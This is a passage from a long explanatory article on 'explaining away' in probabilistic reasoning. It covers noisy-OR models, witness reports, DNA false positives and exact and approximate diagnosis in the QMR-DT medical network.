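Philosophers have used these results to examine a common argument, in which someone rejects a hypothesis because another already explains the evidence. Glass (2016), in *Explaining Away and the Cognitive Science of Religion*, uses the example of a car that won't start. The battery might be flat or the starter motor faulty. Finding a flat battery removes the reason to suspect the starter motor, but it doesn't show that the motor works. If the two faults are independent, the motor is at least as likely to be faulty as it was before the car failed to start.

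Glass connects this to a distinction between two kinds of defeater, or reason to give up a belief. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, while an undercutting defeater only removes a reason for holding it. A negative relation between two hypotheses before the evidence produces a rebutting defeater, while competition through the evidence is closely related to undercutting. Because of the floor, if two hypotheses are independent and neither makes the evidence less likely, accepting one can at most undercut the other.

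Undercutting can still greatly reduce belief. A hypothesis with a prior of 0.001 might rise to 0.9 because it seems to be the only good explanation of some evidence. If a rival then turns out to be true and fully accounts for that evidence, the hypothesis returns to 0.001. It is then improbable because of its low prior, so people who disagree about the prior will also disagree about how probable the hypothesis is after learning of the rival.

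Schupbach and Glass (2017), in *Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity*, use the same distinction to define competition between scientific hypotheses. Their measure adds direct competition, which exists before the evidence, to indirect competition, which arises through the evidence. They cite a theorem from Glass's earlier chapter, *Can Evidence for Design be Explained Away?* (2012), that separates the two and is the logarithm of the odds-ratio calculation above. For the cats whose owners often keep both, the evidence contributes −2.70 and the prior relation +2.20, so the sum is negative and the hypotheses compete.

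The main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. An asteroid impact and massive volcanic eruptions in India are possible causes, and both could have happened. Supporters of the impact hypothesis have argued that volcanism is unnecessary because an impact accounts for the evidence by itself. Some critics reply that the evidence is much more probable given both causes than given an impact alone. Other critics have suggested that the impact sped up the eruptions, which would make the two hypotheses support each other directly.

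Schupbach and Glass also simulated what happens when a reasoner wrongly treats two hypotheses as mutually exclusive. They measured direct competition on a scale from −1, where each hypothesis implies the other, to 1, where they exclude each other. At each level they generated ten million random cases and checked whether the simplified model, which assumes exclusivity, gave the same most probable hypothesis as the correct model. The two models agreed more than 97 percent of the time when direct competition was above about 0.5, and about 70 percent of the time near −1, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

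The simplified model did much worse at finding every hypothesis that was more likely true than false. It identified fewer than 75 percent of them when direct competition was 0.3, and only 35 percent near −1. Assuming exclusivity is therefore fairly safe for choosing a single best explanation, but it can miss a second explanation that is also true.

One could defend exclusivity by rewording "there was an impact" as "an impact was the primary cause", since only one cause can be primary. Schupbach and Glass object that the reworded hypothesis already implies that the extinction happened, so it no longer makes sense to ask how well it predicts the extinction. Henderson (2022), in *On the mutual exclusivity of competing hypotheses*, considers the related puzzle of why a hypothesis with one cause seems to compete with a hypothesis that combines several, even though the combination implies the single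 cause. In the cat example, "Persian" and "Persian and tabby" are compatible, but "Persian only" and "both" are not. After finding prints, the probability of "Persian only" is 0.57 and that of "both" is 0.07.

Some explanations don't compete, because one leads to the other. Harman imagines a detective investigating a death whose possible explanations include strangling, poisoning and a lack of oxygen to the brain. Strangling and poisoning would normally be rivals, but learning that the victim was strangled makes a lack of oxygen more likely, because strangling kills by cutting off the brain's oxygen.

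This limit matters for arguments that science has explained away God. In *Two Types of "Explaining Away" Arguments in the Cognitive Science of Religion*, Van Eyghen distinguishes arguments that scientific findings are incompatible with religion from arguments that those findings make supernatural beings superfluous, and considers the second kind more promising. If theism and science are independent explanations of the natural world, an argument of the second kind can remove the support that the natural world gave to theism, but it cannot lower the probability of theism below its starting point. That would take a different argument, for example that the evidence is less likely if God exists.

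Glass doubts that even this much follows, because theism and science may not be independent. Many theists believe that God acts through the laws of nature, so the two would form a chain like the one from strangling to lack of oxygen. If theism also makes an orderly, law-governed world more likely, accepting the scientific explanation does not lower belief in God. Glass admits that critics can dispute whether theism and science are positively related. They would then disagree about how the two are related before considering the evidence, and showing that science explains the evidence well doesn't settle that.

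Philosophers also disagree about whether a prior relationship between the causes should count. Glass and McCartney (2016) write in *Guest Editorial for Special Issue on 'Explaining and Explaining Away'* that Schupbach counts only competition through the evidence, while they also count any direct influence between the causes. The two views differ when 70 percent of Persian owners keep a tabby. Meeting the Persian reduces the prints' likelihood ratio for a tabby from 7.9 to 1.08, so on Schupbach's view the Persian explains the prints away. But the tabby's probability rises from 0.69 to 0.72, so on Glass and McCartney's view it doesn't. They grant that Schupbach's definition captures the mechanism more clearly, but theirs shows whether belief in the tabby should go up or down.

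## What changes when the effect is only reported?

Often we can't observe the effect directly and have only a sign of it, such as a rash that suggests a fever or a neighbour's report of paw prints. The strength of this evidence depends on the sign's report ratio, Λ, which is the probability of the sign if the effect occurred divided by its probability if it didn't. If a neighbour is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not there are prints, a report of prints has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and a report of no prints has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9.

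Quite different witnesses can have the same ratio. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, study testimony in court. They point out that a poor observer who is reluctant to testify to something can be as valuable as a good observer who is keen to. A neighbour who mentions only 9 percent of real prints, but invents them in just 1 percent of clean houses, also has a ratio of 9. (The same neighbour's silence means very little, since its ratio is 0.91 / 0.99.)

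To find what a report implies about cause B, count the two ways it can arise: the effect occurred, or it didn't and the report came anyway. Up to a common factor,

P(report | B absent) = Λ × (1 − Q) + Q

P(report | B present) = Λ × (1 − q_B × Q) + q_B × Q

Dividing the second line by the first and collecting terms gives

likelihood ratio of a report = (Λ − (Λ − 1) × q_B × Q) / (Λ − (Λ − 1) × Q)

This ratio rises steadily with Λ. At Λ = 0 the report proves that the effect is absent, and the ratio is q_B, as before. At Λ = 1 the report is uninformative and the ratio is 1. As Λ grows without limit, the ratio approaches its value for an observed effect. A report can therefore never move belief in B further than direct observation would.

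The table gives the tabby's probability, starting from 0.1, for the neighbour who is right 90 percent of the time.

| Evidence | Λ | Persian unknown | Persian present | Persian absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor sees prints | no limit | 0.30 | 0.107 | 0.64 |
| Neighbour reports prints | 9 | 0.24 | 0.107 | 0.37 |
| None | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Neighbour reports no prints | 1/9 | 0.033 | 0.068 | 0.032 |
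| Visitor sees that there are none | 0 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

### The ceiling set by the witness

Subtracting 1 from the likelihood ratio shows what limits a positive report:

likelihood ratio of a report = 1 + p_B × Q × (Λ − 1) / (Λ − (Λ − 1) × Q)

When Λ is above 1, this is largest at Q = 1, where it equals 1 + p_B × (Λ − 1). The ceiling holds even if there is no leak and the visitor has ruled out every other cause. Seeing prints would then prove that there is a tabby, but the neighbour's report multiplies the odds of one by at most 7.4, which raises the probability from 0.1 to at most 0.45.

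With a leak, both ceilings apply. These are the highest likelihood ratios for a cause of strength 0.8:

| Witness is right | No leak | Leak 0.01 | Leak 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 7.4 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 99% of the time | 79 | 40 | 13.6 |
| 99.9% of the time | 799 | 73 | 15.9 |
| Always | no limit | 80 | 16.2 |

Support for weak causes shrinks the most when the effect is only reported. If the tabby left prints in only one house in a thousand, the neighbour's report would multiply the tabby's odds by only 1.008, even without a leak, because the neighbour is far more likely to invent a report than such a cat is to leave a print.

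A negative report multiplies the odds of B by at least 1 − p_B × (1 − Λ). Even a cause that never fails keeps at least a fraction Λ of its odds, so only a fully reliable report can rule it out. The strength of a negative report also depends on the leak, whereas the strength of a missing effect does not. If strays left prints in half of all houses, the neighbour's negative report would multiply the tabby's odds by 0.39 instead of 0.31, because prints would be more likely in any house and the neighbour would more often have missed some.

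Schum and Martin find that a chain of reasoning can't be stronger than its weakest link, and that the position of the weak link doesn't matter if each stage depends only on the next. The noisy-OR shows this neatly when B has strength 1 and every other listed cause is absent. Seeing the effect then has a likelihood ratio of M = 1/λ, and a report of it has a ratio of

Λ × M / (Λ + M − 1)

Swapping Λ and M doesn't change the result. It is 6.4 whether the witness has a ratio of 9 and the effect a ratio of 20, or the reverse.

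### A reported DNA match

Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003) derive the same limit for forensic tests in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*. In noisy-OR terms, the cause is that the suspect left the sample, and the effect is that the two DNA profiles really match. The leak is the probability that someone else's profile matches by coincidence. The laboratory is the witness, and if it never misses a true match, its report ratio is one divided by its false-positive probability.

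Suppose the probability of a coincidental match is one in a billion and the laboratory wrongly reports a match one time in a thousand. A reported match then multiplies the odds by about 1,000, not by a billion. If the police found the suspect by searching a database and the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, the posterior odds are about even. Commentators cited by Thompson and colleagues put the false-positive rate between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, yet juries usually heard only the probability of a coincidental match.

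In 1993 a jury in Tulsa convicted Timothy Durham of rape despite eleven alibi witnesses, partly because a laboratory had mistaken a mixture of two people's DNA for a single profile that matched his. Later tests excluded him, and he left prison in 1997. Thompson and colleagues warn that retesting may repeat an error of interpretation like this one.

### Several witnesses, and witnesses who know too much

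If two neighbours make mistakes independently and both report prints, their report ratios multiply to 81. The tabby's probability rises to 0.29, still below the 0.30 it reaches when the visitor sees the prints directly. Multiplying the *tabby's* likelihood ratios instead would be a mistake. One report has a ratio of 2.8 for the tabby, and squaring it gives 7.8, about twice the ratio for seen prints, which would raise the tabby's probability to 0.47. Schum and Martin call this double-counting and find it most serious when the first witness is highly credible, because the second then adds almost nothing.

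The limits also assume that the causes affect the report only through the effect. Suppose the neighbour never looked at the floor, and mentions prints only after seeing a tabby run past. The report would prove that there is a tabby, although the prints could not. Schum and Martin find such cases in court, where a witness's behaviour may depend on whether the defendant is guilty. An evasive "I don't remember" can be stronger evidence than certain knowledge of the event in question.

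### Doubting a negative report

After a positive report, meeting one cat lowers the probability of the other, as it does when the visitor sees prints, but by less. After a negative report, meeting one cat raises the probability of the other. For example, when the neighbour says there were no prints, the tabby's probability falls to 0.033. If the visitor then meets a Persian, the tabby's probability rises to 0.068.

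Meeting the Persian makes the visitor doubt the report. Before the meeting, the visitor gives prints a probability of 0.04. A Persian usually leaves prints, so once the visitor knows there is one, that probability rises to 0.54, and the neighbour has probably overlooked them. The tabby's probability is now an average of its value if there are prints, 0.107, and its value if there are none, 0.022. Cruz and colleagues include this case in their mosquito experiment and explain it the same way, with a missing rash as uncertain evidence that a patient has no fever.

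The rise can't take the tabby's probability above its prior of 0.1. For any Λ below 1, the likelihood ratio is at most 1 whichever other causes are present, so a rival cause can weaken the negative report's evidence against the tabby but can't turn it into support. The rival would cancel that evidence completely only if it always produced the effect.

Henrion and Druzdzel had noted that indirect evidence for an effect makes its causes dependent, but their theorem about the direction covered only an effect that someone had observed. Druzdzel and Henrion extended it to reports. In outline, their proof replaces each entry of the two-cause table with the probability of the report, which is proportional to

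1 + (Λ − 1) × P(effect | causes)

Write D₊ for the determinant of the original table when the effect is present and D₋ for the determinant when it is absent. The determinant of the new table then simplifies to

(Λ − 1) × (Λ × D₊ − D₋)

In a noisy-OR, D₋ is zero and D₊ is −(1 − λ) × p_A × p_B, which leaves

−Λ × (Λ − 1) × (1 − λ) × p_A × p_B

This is negative for Λ above 1 and positive for Λ between 0 and 1. It vanishes only at Λ = 0, when the effect is certainly absent, and at Λ = 1, when the report is uninformative. (Druzdzel and Henrion write the report ratio as a small λ, which is easy to confuse with the leak.)

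The reversal, measured by the odds ratio between the two cats, is strongest when the witness is right about 89 percent of the time. A much more accurate witness leaves little doubt, and a much less accurate one hardly lowers belief in the first place.

The reversal doesn't require the mechanisms to fail exactly independently. If the probability of prints with both cats is 0.995 instead of 0.981, D₋ is slightly negative, and the direction changes at Λ = 0.019 instead of 0. Meeting the Persian still raises belief in the tabby unless the neighbour is right more than 98 percent of the time.

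### Agosta's belief surface

Agosta plots all these cases as one surface whose height is the belief in B. One horizontal axis is a, the probability of the other cause before any evidence about the effect. The other is f, the support for the effect, from 0 to 1. The formula weights the effect's presence by f and its absence by 1 − f, so the report ratio is f / (1 − f). The neighbour's two reports are at f = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

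Agosta draws the surface for a prior of one half and two equally strong causes. With a strength of 0.8 for both and a leak of 0.05, its heights are:

| Support f | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The surface is level along the edge f = 0 because the causes stay independent when the effect is certainly absent. It is level again along the line f = 0.5, where there is no evidence and belief equals the prior. Explaining away appears along the edge f = 1, which slopes down towards the prior as the other cause becomes more probable. The reversal appears between f = 0 and f = 0.5, where the surface lies below the prior and slopes gently up as the other cause becomes more probable.

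Agosta writes that "decreasing f increases the belief in both parents", but this is backwards. By the formula, and in the table, belief rises as f increases. The slip may come from a change of notation, since r, s, t and u are probabilities of an absent effect in the first part of the paper and of a present effect in the formula for the surface. Using the earlier meanings in the later formula would reverse the direction of the surface. The range "1/2 ≤ f ≤ 0" is also a misprint for 0 ≤ f ≤ 1/2.

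Agosta describes the dependence in that range as slight because it disappears at both ends, but its size depends on the causes' strengths. If both causes had a strength of 0.99, belief in B at f = 0.1 would rise from 0.11 with the other cause absent to 0.48 with it present, a change nearly as large as the fall at f = 1.

### When someone reports a probability

The support f differs from the probability of the effect. In the cat example, f = 0.9 gives prints a probability of only 0.78 because prints were fairly improbable to begin with. A visitor who glimpses the floor by candlelight and concludes "I am now 90 percent sure there are prints" gives a different kind of information from a neighbour who is right 90 percent of the time.

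In the terms used by Peng, Zhang and Pan (2010) in *Bayesian Network Reasoning with Uncertain Evidences*, the neighbour's report is virtual evidence and the visitor's conclusion is soft evidence. Virtual evidence requires the probability of the report given the event, while soft evidence concerns the probability of the event given what someone has observed (*Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, 2022). The usual method for soft evidence is a rule by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which takes the results for when the event is certain to have happened and certain not to have happened, and averages them using the event's new probabilities as weights. For the tabby this gives 0.9 × 0.298 + 0.1 × 0.022 = 0.27, compared with 0.24 for the neighbour's report. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) shows that the two methods can also give substantially different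 answers for a medical test.

Peng and colleagues describe how to convert one kind into the other. For a yes-or-no effect, the report ratio Λ is the new odds of the effect divided by the old odds. The visitor's 90 percent is odds of 9, and the old odds of prints were 0.395, so Λ is 9/0.395, or about 23.

The distinction determines whether the reversal occurs. Suppose the visitor is only 10 percent sure that there are prints, which makes the probability of the tabby 0.049, and then meets the Persian. If the visitor treats the glimpse as a fallible report, meeting the Persian makes prints more likely, and the probability of the tabby rises to 0.086. If the visitor instead holds the probability of prints at 10 percent, the probability of the tabby falls to 0.030.

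## What happens to the limits when there are many effects?

The limits so far apply to a single effect, but a doctor or a mechanic usually observes several. The standard model is a network with two layers, with causes in the upper layer and effects in the lower. The causes are independent before we see any evidence. Each effect is a noisy-OR of the causes linked to it, with its own leak and strengths. Once we know which causes are present, the effects are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

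In medicine the causes are diseases and the effects are findings (including symptoms, signs and test results). The best-known network of this kind is QMR-DT, which researchers at Stanford derived from the diagnostic program QMR. Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (2022) count 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 links between them in *A Probabilistic Reformulation of the Quick Medical Reference System*, a paper from 1990. QMR graded how often each disease produces each finding on a scale from 1 to 5, and one of its developers translated the grades into strengths of 0.025, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.985. The priors came from the records of 192,000 patients who left American hospitals in 1984.

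### Missing findings multiply

Suppose a visitor checks the sofa for cat hair as well as the floor for prints, and that hair follows the same table as prints. For any given combination of cats, the probability of finding neither sign is the noisy-OR's product for prints times the same product for hair. Collecting the factors cat by cat leaves one number for each cat, so

odds of cause i after missing findings = product of its failure probabilities for those findings × odds before

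Two missing effects multiply the tabby's odds by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which lowers its probability from 0.1 to 0.0044. The cats stay independent, as they do after one missing effect.

One missing effect lowers the odds of a weak cause only a little, but many together can lower them a lot. If a cause has a strength of 0.5 for each effect, seven missing effects divide its odds by 128, which lowers its probability from 0.5 to below 0.01. The calculation takes one multiplication for each link between a cause and a missing effect, so the work grows only in proportion to the evidence. In QMR-DT, a single missing finding divides a disease's odds by at most 67, but there is no limit to how far a long list of missing findings can lower them.

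This relies on the findings failing independently. A tabby that lives in the shed leaves neither prints nor hair indoors, so if there are no prints, the missing hair adds little evidence. QMR-DT has a similar overlap in its three findings for raised levels of the enzyme SGOT, one for each range of values. If the blood test is normal, all three are absent. When Middleton, Shwe and colleagues evaluated the network in 1991 (*Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*), they entered only the mildest of the three, which avoided counting one test three times.

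### Observed findings do not

If the visitor finds both prints and hair, it is tempting to multiply their likelihood ratios. Each sign alone has a ratio of 3.8 for the tabby when nobody has checked for a Persian, and 3.82 squared is 14.6. The correct ratio for the pair is only 4.3, because a Persian could account for both signs:

P(both signs | tabby) = 0.8 × 0.81² + 0.2 × 0.981² = 0.717

P(both signs | no tabby) = 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.905² = 0.166

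The signs are independent only if we know which cats are in the house. If we don't, finding prints makes a Persian more likely, which makes the hair less surprising.

We can work out what each further sign adds. Among houses that have shown every sign so far, let w be the probability of a Persian if there is a tabby, and v its probability if there isn't. The next sign then multiplies the tabby's odds by

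gain = (0.81 + 0.171 × w) / (0.05 + 0.855 × v)

Before any signs, w and v are both 0.2 and the gain is 3.8. As the signs accumulate, w and v both approach 1, because a Persian is more reliable than a tabby and so a long unbroken run of signs is evidence of a Persian. The gain approaches 0.981 / 0.905, or 1.084, which is also the gain from a single sign in a house where the visitor has already met the Persian.

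| Signs observed | Joint ratio for the tabby | Gain from the last sign | Probability of a tabby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.82 | 3.82 | 0.298 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 1.13 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 4.14 | 0.96 | 0.315 |
| 9 | 3.54 | 0.996 | 0.282 |
| 20 | 5.45 | 1.07 | 0.377 |
| 50 | 56.4 | 1.08 | 0.862 |

Each sign from the third to the ninth slightly *lowers* belief in the tabby. After two signs, a house without a tabby almost certainly has a Persian (v is 0.99), which leaves a third sign with probability 0.905. A house with a tabby probably has no Persian (w is 0.27), and a tabby alone leaves a third sign with probability only 0.81. A sign can't lower belief in the tabby if the tabby is at least as reliable as the Persian.

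A single observed effect never counts against a cause that is independent of its rivals. But the first sign makes the two cats dependent, so a later sign can count against one of them. The joint ratio for all the signs still can't fall below 1, because adding a tabby makes every sign at least as likely, whatever other cats there are.

If the visitor has ruled out the Persian, the ratios do multiply. Two signs then multiply the tabby's odds by 16.2 × 16.2, or 262, and raise its probability to 0.97. Several effects can therefore together exceed the ceiling that the leak sets for one. A sign that only a tabby could leave helps in the same way, even if the Persian's presence is unknown. Red hairs with a strength of 0.8 and a leak of 0.05 would multiply the tabby's odds by 16.2 on top of the 3.8 from the prints, raising its probability to 0.87.

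### Comparing three models of multiple diseases

Some diagnostic programs did multiply the ratios. Heckerman and Shwe call this the multimembership Bayes model, because it allows a patient to have several diseases but updates each one as if the others did not exist. It is mathematically equivalent to the scoring in QMR and to a rule in MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s for diagnosing infections. They compared it with the noisy-OR and with simple Bayes, which assumes that every patient has exactly one disease. These are the three models' answers for the cats after the visitor finds both prints and hair:

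| Model | Tabby | Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Multimembership Bayes | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Simple Bayes | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Heckerman and Shwe took 20 difficult cases from the *American Journal of Medicine* in which pathologists had established the diagnosis at autopsy. The cases had between 18 and 51 observed findings, and about half involved more than one disease. All three models used the strengths, leaks and priors of QMR-DT, so they differed only in what they assumed to be independent.

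In the first case, the noisy-OR gave five diseases a probability above 0.5. Multimembership Bayes did so for 43 of the 50 diseases that the noisy-OR ranked highest, and simple Bayes did so for none. Multimembership Bayes multiplies the ratios for all 51 observed findings, so it counts the same evidence again for every disease that could explain it. Simple Bayes gives probabilities that are too low, because they must add up to 1 even when a patient has four diseases, as this patient did.

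The noisy-OR agreed best with the autopsies overall, although simple Bayes came closer in some cases with a single disease. But it was far from reliable, ranking the true disease 74th, 116th and 212th in three cases. Heckerman and Shwe judged agreement from charts of the individual cases and gave no overall score, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the errors than for the size of the noisy-OR's advantage. They also point out that an autopsy shows what the patient had, which may not be what the recorded findings made most probable.

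### How well QMR-DT diagnosed

Middleton and colleagues tested the network on 23 easier cases from *Scientific American Medicine*, a course for practising doctors. Each had one correct disease and, on average, 18 observed and 20 missing findings. QMR-DT ranked the correct disease first in 12 cases and QMR in 11. QMR placed it in the top five in 21 cases and QMR-DT in 18, but the overall difference in ranks was not statistically significant. QMR's developers designed it to question a doctor as it went along, but this test ran it only once per case.

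Replacing all the disease priors with 0.001 made no significant difference to the ranks, but replacing all the leaks with 0.00001 did. The correct disease was in the top ten in 20 cases with the original leaks and in only 16 with the uniform ones. In one case, the correct disease, giant cell arteritis, fell from 1st to 352nd. The original leaks had a median of about 0.0002 and a mean of 0.002, so the uniform value was much too low for common findings. When the leak is that small, a disease that doesn't explain a stray finding becomes much less probable relative to any disease that does. Each finding has its own leak, so the effect of errors in the leaks grows with the number of observed findings.

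QMR-DT did poorly on a case of thyroid cancer for another reason. It ranked the cancer 57th, while QMR ranked it second. The patient had a raised level of the thyroid hormone T3, which the network did not link to this cancer, so it ranked an inflammation of the thyroid higher. The patient's use of contraceptive pills was meant to explain the hormone level, but QMR-DT listed pill use as a finding and had no links between findings. Shwe and colleagues concluded that such links would probably have helped.

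### Calculating the exact answer with Quickscore

With 534 diseases there are 2^534 combinations to average over. The shortcut for missing findings doesn't work directly for observed ones, because the probability of an observed finding is one minus a product. Quickscore, which Heckerman (2013), in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases*, introduced in 1989, gets round this by turning observed findings into missing ones. For two signs,

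P(prints and hair) = 1 − P(no prints) − P(no hair) + P(neither)

The last term is there because subtracting the two before it removes the houses with neither sign twice. Every term on the right now concerns only missing signs, so we can average over each cat separately. For a single missing sign this gives the same 0.717 as before (0.7167 to four places), and for both it gives

P(neither) = 0.95² × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1²) × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2²) = 0.6543

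The result is 1 − 0.7167 − 0.7167 + 0.6543, or 0.221. Setting the tabby's prior to 1 and repeating the calculation gives 0.717, the probability of both signs if there is a tabby. Multiplying by the real prior of 0.1 and dividing by 0.221 gives the posterior, 0.32. (Heckerman's description leaves out the multiplication by the prior. Without it, the answer here would be 3.2, which can't be a probability.)

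For any number of findings, each observed one contributes a bracket of the form "1 minus a product". Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every subset S of the observed findings:

P(all the evidence) = sum over S of (−1)^|S| × M(S)

Here M(S) is the probability that the findings in S and the missing findings are all absent. Writing b_i for the prior of cause i, and q_if for its failure probability for finding f, and taking each inner product over those same findings,

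M(S) = product of (1 − λ_f) × product over causes i of (1 − b_i + b_i × product of q_if)

Each additional observed finding adds a bracket with two terms, which doubles the number of subsets and the computing time. An additional absent finding only adds a factor to each term. Nine observed findings took less than a minute on a Macintosh II, and at that rate twenty would take about 2,000 times as long.

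Difficult cases have more findings than that. In their 1999 paper, *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, Jaakkola and Jordan (2011) used 48 such cases, with a median of 36 observed findings. They estimated that Quickscore would need an average of 50 years per case. Quickscore also loses precision because it adds and subtracts many large terms to reach a small total, and they ran into rounding errors at about 16 findings.

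In *Symbolic Probabilistic Inference in large BN2O networks*, a paper from 1994, D'Ambrosio (2013) reduced the computation by expanding the brackets in a better order. Once a program has expanded the findings that link many diseases, the remaining findings may split into groups that share no diseases, and the program can handle each group separately. In one case, ten remaining findings split into groups of five, four and one, which made the work about 32 times smaller. The method finished eight of ten cases from *Scientific American Medicine* within 20 minutes each, but only one of ten difficult cases.

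D'Ambrosio also noticed that the findings that take the most computation are usually the least informative. Some have as many as 150 possible causes, so observing such a finding hardly favours any of them. When the program processed the findings with the fewest causes first, the disease that finally ranked first already did so after one observed finding in five of the ten difficult cases. In two others, it took 16 and 20 findings.

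### Bounding the answer by search

Useful limits on a posterior can sometimes be found even when the exact value can't. *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (Henrion 2013, originally from 1991) describes a method called TopN, which examines only the most promising combinations of diseases and bounds the total probability of the rest. TopN doesn't need the probability of all the evidence because it measures the probability of each combination relative to that of "no disease". For example, after the visitor finds prints, "tabby only" is 1.8 times as probable as "no cats", "Persian only" is 4.5 times as probable, and "both" is 0.55 times as probable.

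The search for the most probable combination of diseases starts from "no disease" and adds one disease at a time. In the cat example, adding a tabby to "no cats" multiplies the probability by 1.8, but adding it to "Persian only" multiplies it by 0.12. Henrion proves that a disease's multiplier never rises as other diseases are added to the combination. The multiplier is the disease's prior odds times the factor by which the disease raises the probability of the findings. Negative product synergy, the property behind explaining away, makes this factor smaller when another cause is already present. So once a disease's multiplier falls to 1 or below, the search can ignore that disease for the rest of the branch.

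The same property gives an upper bound on the total for the combinations the search has not examined. If the multipliers stayed as high as they are at "no cats", the total for all four combinations would be (1 + 1.8) × (1 + 4.5), or about 15.5. Assuming that any further cat would make prints certain gives a tighter upper bound of 8.8. Assuming that further cats would not make prints any more likely, so that only their priors count, gives a lower bound of 1 / (0.9 × 0.8), or 1.4. The probability of "no cats" is one divided by the total, so it must lie between 0.11 and 0.72. The exact value is 0.127, and the bounds move closer together as the search examines more combinations.

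None of the three bounds requires a noisy-OR, but the first upper bound requires negative product synergy. With missing findings, the absent half of each table must meet the same condition. The noisy-OR meets it because its determinant there is zero.

Henrion tested TopN on 12 cases small enough to check with Quickscore, with an average of nine observed findings. TopN took 18 seconds on average. Its bounds left a median of 0.21 of the probability unaccounted for and were useless in the worst case, but its best estimates were typically within about 0.01 of the exact answers. Jaakkola and Jordan object that these cases involved few diseases. If a patient may have many diseases, a few combinations might not account for most of the probability.

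### Bounding the answer with tangents

Jaakkola and Jordan instead replace an observed finding with something that behaves like a missing one. Let x be the sum of −ln q_i over the causes that are present, plus −ln(1 − λ) for the leak. The probability of the finding is then 1 − e^−x. Its logarithm, plotted against x, is a curve that bends downwards, so every tangent lies above it. A tangent with slope ξ gives

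P(finding | causes) ≤ C × (1 − λ)^−ξ × product of q_i^−ξ over the causes that are present

where C = ξ^ξ / (1 + ξ)^(1 + ξ). The right-hand side is a product with one factor per cause, just as for a missing finding, except that each factor now raises the odds of its cause. The cost is therefore proportional to the number of causes. Any slope gives a valid bound, and the program looks for the one that makes it tightest.

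With only two causes, the bound is loose. For the paw prints, the best slope is about 0.41, which gives an upper bound of 0.63 on a probability of 0.28. Using the tangent in place of the real finding would multiply the tabby's odds by 1.9 instead of 3.8. The method is meant for findings with many possible causes, because the causes' contributions tend to average out. For the 8 to 16 findings per case that the tangents represented worst, Jaakkola and Jordan kept the exact form and used Quickscore.

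A different inequality gives a lower bound by dividing the credit for a finding among its possible causes. Together, the two bounds give an interval for each disease's posterior. The lower end of the interval is the lower bound on the probability of the evidence with the disease present, divided by the sum of that bound and the upper bound with the disease absent. Across all 48 cases, about a third of the intervals were tight and nearly half excluded almost nothing, partly because of rounding errors in Quickscore.

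The tangents were more useful for estimating probabilities than for setting guaranteed limits on them. In the four cases that Quickscore could solve, a list of the diseases with the highest estimates needed 23 entries, on average, to include the 20 most probable diseases. It would have needed more than 50 if the findings that the tangents replaced had been ignored. For 24 harder cases, the list needed 30 entries, compared with 70 for a random sampling method that ran about 30 times as long. The reference answers for those cases came from longer runs of the same sampling method, so that comparison is less certain.

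### What people use now

A computer 1,000 times as fast lets Quickscore handle only about ten more findings. Newer exact methods instead exploit the pattern of links in the network, as D'Ambrosio did. Li, Poupart and van Beek (2014), in *Exploiting Structure in Weighted Model Counting Approaches to Probabilistic Inference*, translate the network into a logical formula and add up the weights of all the ways to make it true. This took 25 seconds on an anonymised version of QMR-DT with 2,560 observed findings, while Quickscore solved none of their test cases. However, they chose to observe the findings with the fewest possible causes, and they calculated only the probability of the evidence, not of each disease. On random networks with 500 diseases, six possible causes per finding and 60 observed findings, their better version failed to solve 3 of 30 cases within an hour.

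Another approach is to keep the network small. The diagnostic program in *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* builds a new network for each patient, containing only the disorders that explain at least one abnormal finding. *Counterfactual diagnosis* says that noisy-ORs remain routine in medical models, and adds a third layer above the diseases for risk factors such as smoking.

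For large networks, approximation is still the usual choice, particularly when a program must also learn the strengths from data. *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023) presents a method that passes messages along the links to find a highly probable combination of causes, and describes an earlier method that updates variational estimates from small batches of data. A program can work faster by inferring all the causes in a single pass from the effects, but according to the paper, such a program picks every cause that is consistent with the effects, so it can't reproduce explaining away.

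## What goes wrong when causes interact, and which models allow for it?

Suppose a Persian and a tabby who share a house keep each other company indoors. Their paws stay clean more often, so a house with both cats has prints only half the time. A cat living alone still leaves prints as often as before, so a modeller who measured the strengths in one-cat houses would miss the interaction. With those strengths, the noisy-OR would put the probability of prints with both cats at 0.981 instead of 0.5. The table shows how this error affects the probability that the tabby is present, which starts at 0.1.

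| Evidence | Tabby, noisy-OR | Tabby, true table |
|---|---|---|
| Prints | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Prints and a Persian | 0.107 | 0.058 |
| No prints | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| No prints and a Persian | 0.022 | 0.37 |

Two of the earlier limits fail here. After finding prints and meeting the Persian, the visitor should think a tabby less likely than at the start. The proof that the probability can't fall below the prior assumed that adding a tabby never makes prints less likely, but in a house with a Persian it now does. For the same reason, finding no prints in such a house raises the probability of a tabby from 0.1 to 0.37, whereas under the noisy-OR a missing effect can only count against a cause.

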